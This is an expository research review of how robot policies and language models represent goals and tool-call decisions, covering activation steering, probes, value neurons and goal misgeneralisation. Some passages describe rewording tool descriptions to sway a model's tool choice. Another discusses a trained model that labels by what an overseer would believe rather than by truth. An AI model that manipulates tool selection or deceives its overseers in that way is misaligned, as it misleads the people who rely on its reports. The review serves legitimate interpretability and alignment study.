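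This is the clearest evidence so far that an engineer can choose a robot's goal by changing values inside its network. The edits worked in four of the five models, and the controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. For Pi0.5, adding the same list of numbers at every word position was enough. For SmolVLA, this failed in all 150 attempts, and the researchers had to use a different list for each position. The edits had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, words and actions in one stream.

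The experiment also shows that an editable representation of a goal is easy to miss. In Pi0.5, the researchers first tried layers 9 and 13 and found nothing, and only later found that layers 2 and 5 worked. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the model had no such representation.

However, the researchers calculated the edit by running the model with the real instruction for the same task, so the edit imitates that instruction. Wentworth's proposal requires more, because the engineer should be able to give the search any goal that the network has a concept for. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions for untrained tasks reduced success to about zero, and an edit that imitates an instruction is unlikely to do better than the instruction.

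In the three models with a separate action expert, the evidence suggests a partial split in which the vision-language part selects the task and the expert turns that selection into coordinates. In SmolVLA, copying another task's activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying them into the vision-language part mostly made the arm stall. But the vision-language part processes both the instruction and the scene, and the scene can determine the task when the instruction is missing. None of these experiments found a separate list of what the robot could do, such as the feasibility scores in SayCan, that stayed the same when the instruction changed.

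Grant and colleagues looked for a finer division between goal and movement within a 1,024-activation layer of Pi0.5's expert. When they took the 20 activations that best distinguish goals and replaced them with values from a different task, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of five task pairs. Replacing all 1,024 made it fail every time in four of the five pairs. They take this as evidence that the goal and the movement occupy separate parts of the layer. But replacing 15 activations associated with the movement did equally little harm, so the simpler explanation may be that the robot tolerates any change to 2% of a layer.

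### Changed movements and changed goals

Almost any edit to a network will change what the robot does, so a change in movement is poor evidence of a change in goal. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for robot manipulation, measures the two separately. It took a policy that internally represents what is about to happen and replaced that representation with one from a run with a different target. It then measured how much the joint commands changed and whether they now favoured the other target over the original.

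| Change | Difference in joint commands | Shift towards the other target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation of the near future replaced | 0.030 radians | 0.56 mm (95% interval −0.02 to 1.30) |
| Whole instruction changed | 0.096 radians | 2.53 mm (0.73 to 5.34) |

Replacing the representation clearly changed the joint commands, but the interval for the shift includes zero. The experiment was exploratory and the interval is wide, so the representation may still have some influence on the goal. If the researchers had measured only the commands, they could easily have reported that they had redirected the robot.

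An edit that changes a robot's goal should still work when circumstances change. Suppose an engineer edits our robot so that it drives to the workshop. To test the edit, she can lock the usual door, leave a key nearby and start the robot from another room. If the robot fetches the key or finds another way in, the edit has changed something that the rest of the network uses as a goal. If it drives into the locked door, the edit has changed only its route. The arm with injected activations failed this kind of test when the experimenters moved the block.

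Even an edit that passes may have changed only one of several places where the network represents its goal. The maze network responded more strongly to real cheese than to edits of all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have helped steer it toward the cheese. To show that a goal has a single location, the engineer would have to disable that location and find that the robot no longer pursues the goal but can still open doors and avoid walls. If other copies of the old goal remain, it may reappear in situations where they outweigh her edit, as the maze network's tendency to head for the top-right corner did when Mini and colleagues chose targets far from it.

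## How language models represent tools and expected success

A tool-using language model gets much of its information about what it can do as text, while a robot has to work this out from camera images. The developer's software gives the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions about the model's role, a list of tools, and a template for tool calls. The list gives each tool's name, description, and arguments, such as a date or an address. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer follows the template, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

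Suppose the prompt for an office building's assistant lists three tools, for checking doors, unlocking doors and sending messages. A user asks it to let an electrician into the store room. The list includes unlocking, but the store room may have an ordinary lock that no software can open. The model can also write calls that aren't on the list, as the smaller models did when they made up invalid ones in the empowerment tests. The list is therefore only evidence about the model's option set.

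The assistant has to determine whether it can unlock this door, whether the request needs a tool at all, which tool to use if so, and whether calling it will get the electrician in. SayCan stored usefulness and feasibility as separate numbers, but a language model only has to produce the next token, and its designers set aside no part of the network for any of these four answers.

### Is the action possible?

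In automated planning, an action is applicable if its preconditions hold. A state *s* is a set of facts, and each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds and a set of facts it deletes. The action is applicable if

pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*,

and the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). For our robot, the preconditions of "open the door" are that the robot is at the door and has the key. The action deletes "door shut" and adds "door open".

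*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme to write test questions with provably correct answers in 13 planning domains. In one domain, eight people swap items. Zoe has a guitar and Dave has ice skates, and the model has to decide whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's skates. She can, because each has the item named. The question doesn't mention what anyone wants, so the model has to answer from the facts and the rules.

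A harder task is to judge whether an action could *become* possible after other actions. A robot without the key can't open the door now, but it can fetch the key first. The table lists scores for three models that were given two worked examples and reasoned step by step. Guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on multiple choice.

| Model | Possible now: yes/no | Possible now: multiple choice | Possible later: yes/no | Possible later: multiple choice |
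|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.4% | 86.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 89.2% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| o1-preview | 93.1% | 95.4% | 72.5% | 85.0% |

These scores come from 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced. Even then, the best models could usually tell which actions a described situation allowed, but they were much less reliable at judging what actions could make possible.

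The scores also depended on the prompt. Without the worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's yes/no score for "possible now" fell from 96.9% to 68.5% on the same questions, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't work out what is possible. Training raised the yes/no score of a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, from 53.8% to 98.8% in the eight domains it trained on and from 50% to 74% in the five others. What it learned evidently carried over only partly to new domains.

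A model can answer such questions correctly and still not use the answer when it acts. Kokel and colleagues cite a trip-planning study in which GPT-4 Turbo got stuck repeating an invalid action in more than 30% of its failed plans, even after receiving feedback that the action was invalid. ACPBench tests only written answers, so it does not show whether the network contains a representation of feasibility that an engineer could edit.

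### Is a tool needed?

A model with a calculator doesn't need it for 12 + 7. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 test environments that cover three reasons for needing a tool: the numbers are too large, the model lacks a fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The hard knowledge tasks are questions about invented people and events, which can't be in any model's training data.

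By default, the six models tested used tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced unnecessary calls but also necessary ones.

The researchers then looked for the missing judgement in the models' activations. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model got it wrong. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict the label. On 2,250 other tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model.

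AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks one group above another. If we randomly pick one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two tasks that need tools score 0.9 and 0.4, and two tasks that need no tools score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs with one task of each kind, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

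The probes' AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.91 on the medium tasks alone, where the models sometimes succeed without a tool and sometimes fail. This suggests that the probes do more than recognise which tasks look hard. Sun and colleagues also report that a probe trained on some environments worked on others in the same category.

In the two Llama models, probes could read this information even when the models' behaviour didn't reflect it. When the researchers told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70B model. The models wrote that they would call a tool, but never produced a valid call. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The Llama failure supports this conclusion less strongly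 than it seems to, because a model that announces a call and gets the format wrong has a problem with writing calls rather than with judging need. The probes show that the information is present but, like any probe, they don't show that the rest of the network uses it.

An engineer can use the information either way. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's answer, which said either that the model could answer without a tool or that it needed one. The model then wrote the rest. The table compares this method with a prompt telling the model to use tools sparingly, with results averaged over the six models.

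| Method | Easy tasks: accuracy | Easy tasks: calls per task | Hard tasks: accuracy | Hard tasks: calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | −6.3 points | −0.55 | −11.1 points | −0.35 |
| First sentence chosen by the probe | −1.1 points | −0.66 | −0.8 points | −0.24 |

This method shows that the judgement the probe extracts is better than the one the models act on. It doesn't test what the original activations do, because it passes the probe's reading back to the model as text.

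Whether a tool counts as "needed" here depends on the model. A small model may need a tool for a task that a large model can do without one. The label also records whether the model would fail without the tool, which makes it hard to distinguish from an estimate of success.

### A tendency to call, and what suppresses it

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied why models call tools so readily in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tracing the decision in Qwen3-8B. This model begins every tool call with a special marker, so they could detect a decision to call a tool just by checking whether the marker was the most likely first token.

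They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one verb. Asking the model to "write" a function led to a tool call, and asking it to "discuss" the function led to a text answer. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect, using 300 for the analysis and 200 for testing. When they copied the activations at the last position of layer 24 from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, the model called the tool every time.

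The tool-call vector is the average difference between these activations across the 300 pairs. Adding it to the activations for "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool in every test, and subtracting it from those for "write" prompts stopped every call. The vector came from coding tasks, but after the researchers adjusted its length, it worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it produced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

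To find out where the tendency to call tools comes from, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call. A "neutral" request stated the task without any of the chosen verbs that strongly cue a call, and an "analysis" request asked the model to discuss or explore the task.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool list and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
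| Role and tool list | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Role and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

In the bottom row, the prompt shows how to write a tool call but doesn't describe any tools, and the model still starts a call. Its tendency to call therefore can't depend on judging that an available tool suits the task. The tool list mainly makes this tendency sensitive to the request, although other text of the same length had some of the same effect.

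Most of the difference between "write" and "discuss" came from "discuss" suppressing the call, rather than from "write" promoting it. In layers 20 to 23, features more active for analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active for execution verbs, and they mostly made a call less likely. When the researchers switched off five of these suppressing features, out of 655,360, the model called the tool in 25.5% of analysis prompts. Suppression also contributed more than promotion in the six other models they tested. The researchers calculated a separate vector for each model. Subtracting it stopped at least 93% of calls in response to requests without an explicit verb in every model except Granite 3.3 8B, where it stopped only 35.5%.

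The two studies may have measured different things. The tool-call vector came from changing what the user wants, for example by replacing "write" with "discuss". The necessity probe came from making the task exceed the model's abilities without changing what the user wants, for example by replacing 12 + 7 with a multiplication of two thirteen-digit numbers. A model could combine both factors into one signal when it decides whether to call a tool, or it could represent whether a tool is needed and have the verb in the request override that.

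### What a request requires

The office assistant has to look up some things and change others. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether activations distinguish such requirements. They sorted requests into eight classes by whether the information has to come from outside, whether the model has to process it, and whether the request changes anything in the world. For example, "book a hotel" changes something, while "find a hotel" only requires looking something up.

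Linear probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights got all three distinctions right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. Simple classifiers given only the words of the request scored 83.3% to 86.0%, so the right answer can often be predicted from the wording alone. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote 220 misleading requests. In one, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up current inventory, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probes' scores fell to 58% to 62%, while the word-based classifiers scored only 36% to 39%. The activations evidently contain information beyond the surface cues, but those cues still affect the probes.

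The models did worse than the probes when they had to name the classes themselves. After four examples, they got all three distinctions right for 54% to 69% of the main test requests. The probes had learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, so this gap doesn't show that the models have knowledge they can't express.

A probe for one distinction can be insensitive to the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.02. This is weak evidence of separate representations, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether altering the activations changed the model's choice of tool.

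### Which tool?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed a model's activations to switch which tool it calls. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them to get a tool vector. To predict which tool a new request needs, they found the tool vector closest in direction to the request's activations. To switch the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they subtracted *a*'s vector from *b*'s, multiplied the difference by 0.7, and added it to the activations.

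In an invented example with two numbers per vector instead of thousands, the vector for a weather tool is (2, 1) and the vector for a calendar tool is (0, 3). Subtracting the weather vector from the calendar vector gives (−2, 2). A new question about the weather produces the activations (1.8, 1.1). Adding 0.7 × (−2, 2) to them gives (0.4, 2.5), which points in almost the same direction as the calendar vector.

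Wu and colleagues tried this on the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools. Across eight models, the edit switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without the edit, the models named the chosen tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most three pairs.

#### What the failures show

Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. In the main experiment, the researchers edited only the last layer, where a change affects only the next token. When they steered a weather request towards get_news, the model wrote "get", as it would have anyway, and then "weather". The edit therefore couldn't switch a request from one "get" tool to another, and it could switch a request for each of the other 11 tools to only one "get" tool. This left at most 165 of the 210 pairs possible, and the models switched 72% to 99%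 of those. When the researchers gave every tool a different first token, "get" tools became as easy to switch to as the rest.

The edit also failed between tools with similar meanings. It never switched between send_email and send_message, whose vectors were nearly parallel. On a set of 15 real programming interfaces, three in each of five subject areas, it usually moved the call to the right area but reached the right interface in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It never succeeded between two interfaces in the same area, and a vector for the whole area worked just as well on the three models tested. In this set, the tool vectors represented the subject, such as finance, rather than the particular tool.

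At the last layer, the vector works mainly by making the first token of the tool's name more likely, and removing the part that does this left at most two successful switches. In the middle layers, removing that part left 92% to 100% of the switches intact, so some of the choice forms before the name is determined. The edit can't depend only on the tools' topic, because it still switched 52% of pairs in one model and 44% in another in a set of airline tools that all share one topic.

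After a switch, the models adapted their arguments to the new tool. When Gemma 3 4B was asked about the weather in Tokyo and steered towards a search tool, it searched for "weather in Tokyo", which is a sensible alternative. When it was asked to translate "hello" into French and steered towards a calculator, it passed the calculator an expression containing the word "translate", though a calculator can't translate. If the model checked whether the tool could do the job, the check didn't prevent the call. But the researchers made the edit at the last layer, and models adapted their arguments in much the same way when given the tool's name directly, so the edit may have come too late for any such check.

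Tool vectors are more useful for flagging likely errors than for choosing which tool to call. In 20 airline tasks, replacing the model's calls with the intended tool identified by the readout changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points. When a request was about equally close to two tool vectors, the model was more likely to call the wrong tool. This signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

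### Rewording a tool's description

A developer can change which tool a model picks by editing the tool's description, without intervening on the model's activations. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested tools with edited descriptions against the originals. The edits included a longer description, a usage example, the instruction to call the tool "whenever possible", and claims that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted it. With these edits combined, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool 75.6% of the time and the original 6.2% of the time. The study compared such edits in ten models, and even a more professional or more casual tone gave the edited tool an overall advantage.

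Responding to these phrases can be reasonable, even though none of them changes what a tool does. A claim that many people trust a tool is some evidence that it works, and a usage example makes a correct call easier to write. An instruction to use the tool whenever possible is closer to a command than to evidence. These edits could therefore affect the estimated chance of success, the choice between tools or the model's representation of what the developer wants. Counting tool calls can't distinguish these effects, but recording the model's activations as well could. If "trusted by over 100,000 users" changed an estimate of success while "call whenever possible" changed only the tendency to call, the model would be treating the first as information and the second as an instruction.

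The result also limits how much an observer can infer from a model's choices. The robot in the locked-door example probably expected something good behind the door it kept choosing, but a language model that keeps choosing one tool may be responding to how that tool is advertised.

### Will it succeed?

A language model has no explicit output like a Q-value or feasibility score, but its activations may still contain an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such an estimate in models answering mathematics and other test questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

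They trained a small network to estimate this value from one layer's activations, using temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a step, the temporal-difference error is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 (without discounting), and training raises the earlier estimate. If the final answer is then wrong, the last error is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

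Next, they removed the inputs that mattered least to this network. Its accuracy hardly changed when fewer than 1% of the activations remained, and they call the remaining ones "value neurons". A neuron here is one number in the layer's list of activations. A second network learned to predict the errors, also from a small number of activations. They call these "dopamine neurons" because dopamine cells in the brain signal the difference between expected and actual reward. In their example, one of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

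Before the model started to write, the estimates were modestly predictive, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and predicted better than the value neurons in Qwen3.5-0.8B on both sets. By the end of an answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. In a search guided by the dopamine neurons, the model wrote four possible continuations at the end of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing a continuation at random.

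The value neurons that mattered most for one set of questions overlapped with those for two other sets much more than they would by chance. Two models trained separately from the same base model also shared many of these neurons.

#### What happens when the neurons are switched off

Xu and colleagues took a model that normally answers 75.2% of a set of mathematics questions correctly and set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. They repeated this for four layers.

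| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy, average of four layers | Accuracy, worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Neurons that predict the next token | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% | 48.2% |

In layer 2, the same edit reduced accuracy on two other sets of reasoning questions by 40.2 and 16.0 points. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed less, rising 3.6 points on one and falling 3.0 on the other. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are necessary for reasoning and specifically related to reward.

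But if a neuron held only an estimate of success, switching it off should disrupt the model's confidence and leave most of its mathematical ability intact, unless the model relies heavily on the estimate to guide its reasoning. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the edit removed something more basic. Xu and colleagues mention that the chosen neurons may overlap with the few activations that are unusually large throughout the network. They also note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. A more informative experiment would change the estimate slightly and check whether the model gives up sooner, looks for another method or asks for help, while keeping its mathematical ability.

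#### Confidence or worth

Every correct answer in the experiments earned the same reward of 1, so the expected reward was the probability of being right. Likewise, SayCan's feasibility scores were probabilities of success, because completing any skill earned 1. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the "value" neurons represent what the model wants or how much an outcome is worth, and Xu and colleagues themselves use the neurons to measure confidence.

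To distinguish expected worth from confidence, an experimenter would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. She could ask the model the same question as a quiz item and as a step in calculating a patient's dose. If the model's accuracy is the same in both cases, the neurons' activity should rise with the stakes if they encode expected worth, but not if they encode only confidence. She could also ask for a deliberately wrong answer to an easy question. The model's answer would then have a low probability of being correct but a high probability of being what the user asked for. Which probability a neuron follows would show whether it tracks correctness or success at the task.

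### Preferences over outcomes

Some evidence about what language models value comes from asking them to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) showed models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and recorded which they preferred. Larger models had more definite preferences, were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

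The researchers then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Their version, known as a Thurstonian model, treats the utility of an outcome as varying randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fit improved as models grew larger. This isn't trivial, because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs while the utility function has only 1,000 numbers to adjust. A model that chose at random or went round in circles would fit badly.

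Whether these are values in any real sense is disputed. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method, presents the coherence of the preferences as a serious challenge to the common assumption that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. Coherence is evidence against random, contradictory biases. But a model that consistently predicted what a particular kind of person would say could also give coherent answers, and its preferences would still come from the data. The origin of a preference also doesn't determine whether the model acts on it, since people act on many values they got from others.

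The work on tool descriptions gives a second reason for caution. If a line of praise can make a model twelve times as likely to choose a tool, the model's choices depend on how an option is presented as well as on its outcome. Consistency across rewordings of a comparison partly addresses this worry, but it doesn't show that the same preferences govern which tool a model calls halfway through a task, when nobody has described the outcomes. Researchers could test this by giving a model two tools whose descriptions differ only in their side effects, and checking whether it picks the one whose side effect has the higher fitted utility.

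Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Utility Engineering compares different outcomes without including that chance, while the work on value neurons varies the chance of achieving a fixed outcome. Neither result shows that a model multiplies value by chance when it picks a tool.

### How distinct are the four inside a model?

The best-supported division is between *whether* to call a tool and *which* tool to call. Gong and colleagues' vector came from prompts with a coding tool but also started and stopped calls to search engines, databases and email, so it doesn't depend on a particular tool. Wu and colleagues' vectors changed which tool the model called. Both studies included Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, which makes the comparison closer than most. However, Wu and colleagues' main prompt had already begun the tool call, so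 the model didn't choose whether to make one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding a tool vector would also change how likely the model is to call a tool.

*Need* and *success* are much harder to separate. Sun and colleagues labelled a tool as needed when the model failed without it, and Xu and colleagues defined value as the probability that the model succeeds, also without tools. On the same question, the two probes would have almost opposite targets. They could be reading the same information. The difference appears only when the tool itself may fail:

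| | Tool works | Tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can manage alone** | Call is optional | Call wastes time |
| **Model can't manage alone** | Call is needed and will succeed | Call is needed but won't help |

Both studies label each task by its row, but an estimate of whether a call will succeed also has to distinguish the columns. In the office example, the assistant can't open the store room without the unlocking tool, and if the lock is an ordinary one, it can't open the room with the tool either. An experimenter could disable some tools, tell the model which ones, and test whether the probe's output for need stays high while an estimate of success falls.

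Researchers have the least internal evidence about *possibility*. The models in ACPBench could often identify which actions a situation allowed, but Choo and colleagues' probes concern what a request requires, not whether the available tools can provide it. The format-only prompts and the translation task sent to a calculator both suggest that a model can begin or complete a call without a working check on whether it is feasible. These conditions are artificial, and the models whose activations the researchers studied had at most 70 billion weights. Larger models may do better, but outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models.

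An intervention could also test whether a model's judgement that it needs a tool is separate from its tendency to call one. The experimenter would give the model a multiplication it can't do alone, subtract the tool-call vector at layer 24, and apply a necessity probe to the layers after that. The subtraction can't affect earlier layers, so including them would make the two look more separate than they are. If the model stopped calling the tool but the probe still indicated that it needed one, the two would be separable by intervention. If the probe's reading also fell, suppressing the call would also have changed what the model represents about its own limits.

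## Predicting behaviour in new situations

An engineer who can't look inside an agent can still test for separability in generalisation by changing the agent's environment and watching how its behaviour adapts. Psychologists have long run such tests on animals and people.

### Changing the reward or the route

In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and put the rat back at the lever with the food supply switched off. If the rat presses as often as before, its pressing has become a habit that no longer depends on what the food is worth to it. The supply is off because the rat could otherwise learn the lever's new value during the test.

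*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes an experiment in which 95 people made choices that led to gold or silver coins. The experimenters set the chance of reward at 90% for one kind of coin and 10% for the other, which encouraged participants to favour the first kind. They then devalued that kind and recorded ten more choices without feedback.

These experiments change what an outcome is worth. An experimenter can instead keep the outcomes the same and change which action leads to each one. An agent may adapt to one change but not the other, depending on what it stores.

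Suppose our robot is at a junction. The left passage leads to room A, where docking gives a reward of 10, and the right passage leads to room B, where docking gives a reward of 4. The robot docks as soon as it enters a room, so the reward comes on its second move. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

An engineer now either swaps the rewards or swaps the rooms that the passages lead to. She carries the robot into each passage several times and lets it drive on from there, so it experiences the change without passing through the junction. Whichever change she made, the robot should turn right when she puts it back at the junction.

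A robot that stores only action values learns new values for the moves it makes inside the passages. It hasn't turned left or right at the junction since the change, so its values there stay at 9 and 3.6 and it still turns left.

A robot with a successor representation chooses correctly when only the rewards change, because it can apply its old predictions to the new rewards. If the passages change, its predictions at the junction are out of date, and it turns left.

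A robot with a full world model stores each move as a separate link. It replaces the link from the left passage to room A with one to room B, makes the corresponding change for the right passage, and recalculates the values at the junction.

| What the robot stores | Left / right before | After swapping payments | After swapping passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 9 / 3.6 | 9 / 3.6 | 9 / 3.6 |
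| Successor representation and payments | 9 / 3.6 | 3.6 / 9 | 9 / 3.6 |
| World model and payments | 9 / 3.6 | 3.6 / 9 | 3.6 / 9 |

A formula in *Reward Bases* shows why a change of route is harder for the successor representation. If T holds the transition probabilities under the current policy, the stored predictions are

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

so a change to T can alter every term after the first. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, agents that store M also have difficulty when the best policy changes, as the earlier robot did when it should have stayed in the workshop.

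### How people do on these tests

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to study how people choose. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. In a relearning phase, the experimenters swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli and started the sequences at the second stimulus. Participants then said which starting stimulus they preferred, although they hadn't seen either since the swap.

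Researchers traditionally treated success at adapting to both changes in reward and changes in the sequence of events as a sign that people were using a world model. In two behavioural studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people were more sensitive to changes in reward. An agent using only stored action values would fail to adapt to either change, while one with a perfectly updated world model would adapt to both. The difference therefore suggests that people partly rely on something like a successor representation, which Momennejad and colleagues say takes less computation than calculating everything from a world model.

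Another possible explanation is that a person with a full world model learns about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. If our robot learned at these rates, one visit to each passage would move its estimates of the payments 90% of the way to the new figures, and it would turn right. If the passages were swapped, one visit would only lower its estimate of the chance that left leads to room A from 1 to 0.7. The robot would still value turning left more highly, at 7.4 against 5.2, and would need a second visit to change its choice.

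An agent that stores action values can also pass both tests if it replays old memories before choosing. Our robot could recall turning left at the junction and combine that memory with the new value of the left passage. Passing a revaluation test therefore shows that an agent has combined old and new information, but not whether it did so by planning when it made its choice. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* examines this use of replay with a game in which 24 people played a thief searching buildings for money.

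### When skill survives but the goal is wrong

In a revaluation test, the experimenter usually knows which reward the agent is pursuing, but with a trained network she may be wrong about the goal, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable to find out whether this agent was heading right or heading for the wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, adding a coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimate. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

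Counting coins can also mislead, because an agent that ignores a coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent with standard training got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have got the extra coins because it learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59% could look like evidence that the agent usually seeks the coin.

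The agent in the mazes with keys and chests was a less clear case of competently pursuing the wrong goal. Going out of its way to gather surplus keys seems to fit that description, but it also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. It had evidently learned to value keys without learning clearly which ones it could pick up.

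Langosco and colleagues also used a calculation to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were steering towards some square of a grid with how probable the path would be if it were following a rule with no goal. One simulated agent went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

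### Why training data can't choose between two goals

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the underlying problem as goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the objective that developers use in training and Ũ some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition.

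Suppose our robot trains in many buildings, and the charging point is always in the north-east corner. One objective rewards docking, and another rewards reaching the north-east corner. The same behaviour is best for both objectives, wherever the walls, keys and doors are.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The argument goes as follows:

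1. Assume that the training method may output any agent that is optimal for U in all the training conditions.
2. An agent that pursues Ũ is optimal for U in those conditions because the two objectives have the same optimal policies there.
3. The method may therefore output an agent that pursues Ũ.
4. If every optimal policy for Ũ does badly on U in some new condition, an agent that skilfully pursues Ũ will do badly there.

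Collecting more data from the same buildings doesn't affect any of these steps. A single building with the charging point elsewhere would remove the ambiguity, although the robot might still not learn the right goal if such buildings were rare.

A language model's goal can be similarly ambiguous. Suppose a model learns to label programs as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the data fit both the goal of saying whether the program is correct and the goal of saying what the engineer would think. These goals lead to different labels when a program has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model in such cases if the training method doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others.

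Step 1 is the easiest part of the argument to challenge, because real training methods favour some goals over others. Given two goals that fit the data, a network may reliably learn one of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. If such preferences are regular enough, one could predict which goal an agent will learn.

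### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict how agents would behave in new situations. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each earlier step gave a reward of −0.1. Three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made 12 possible goals.

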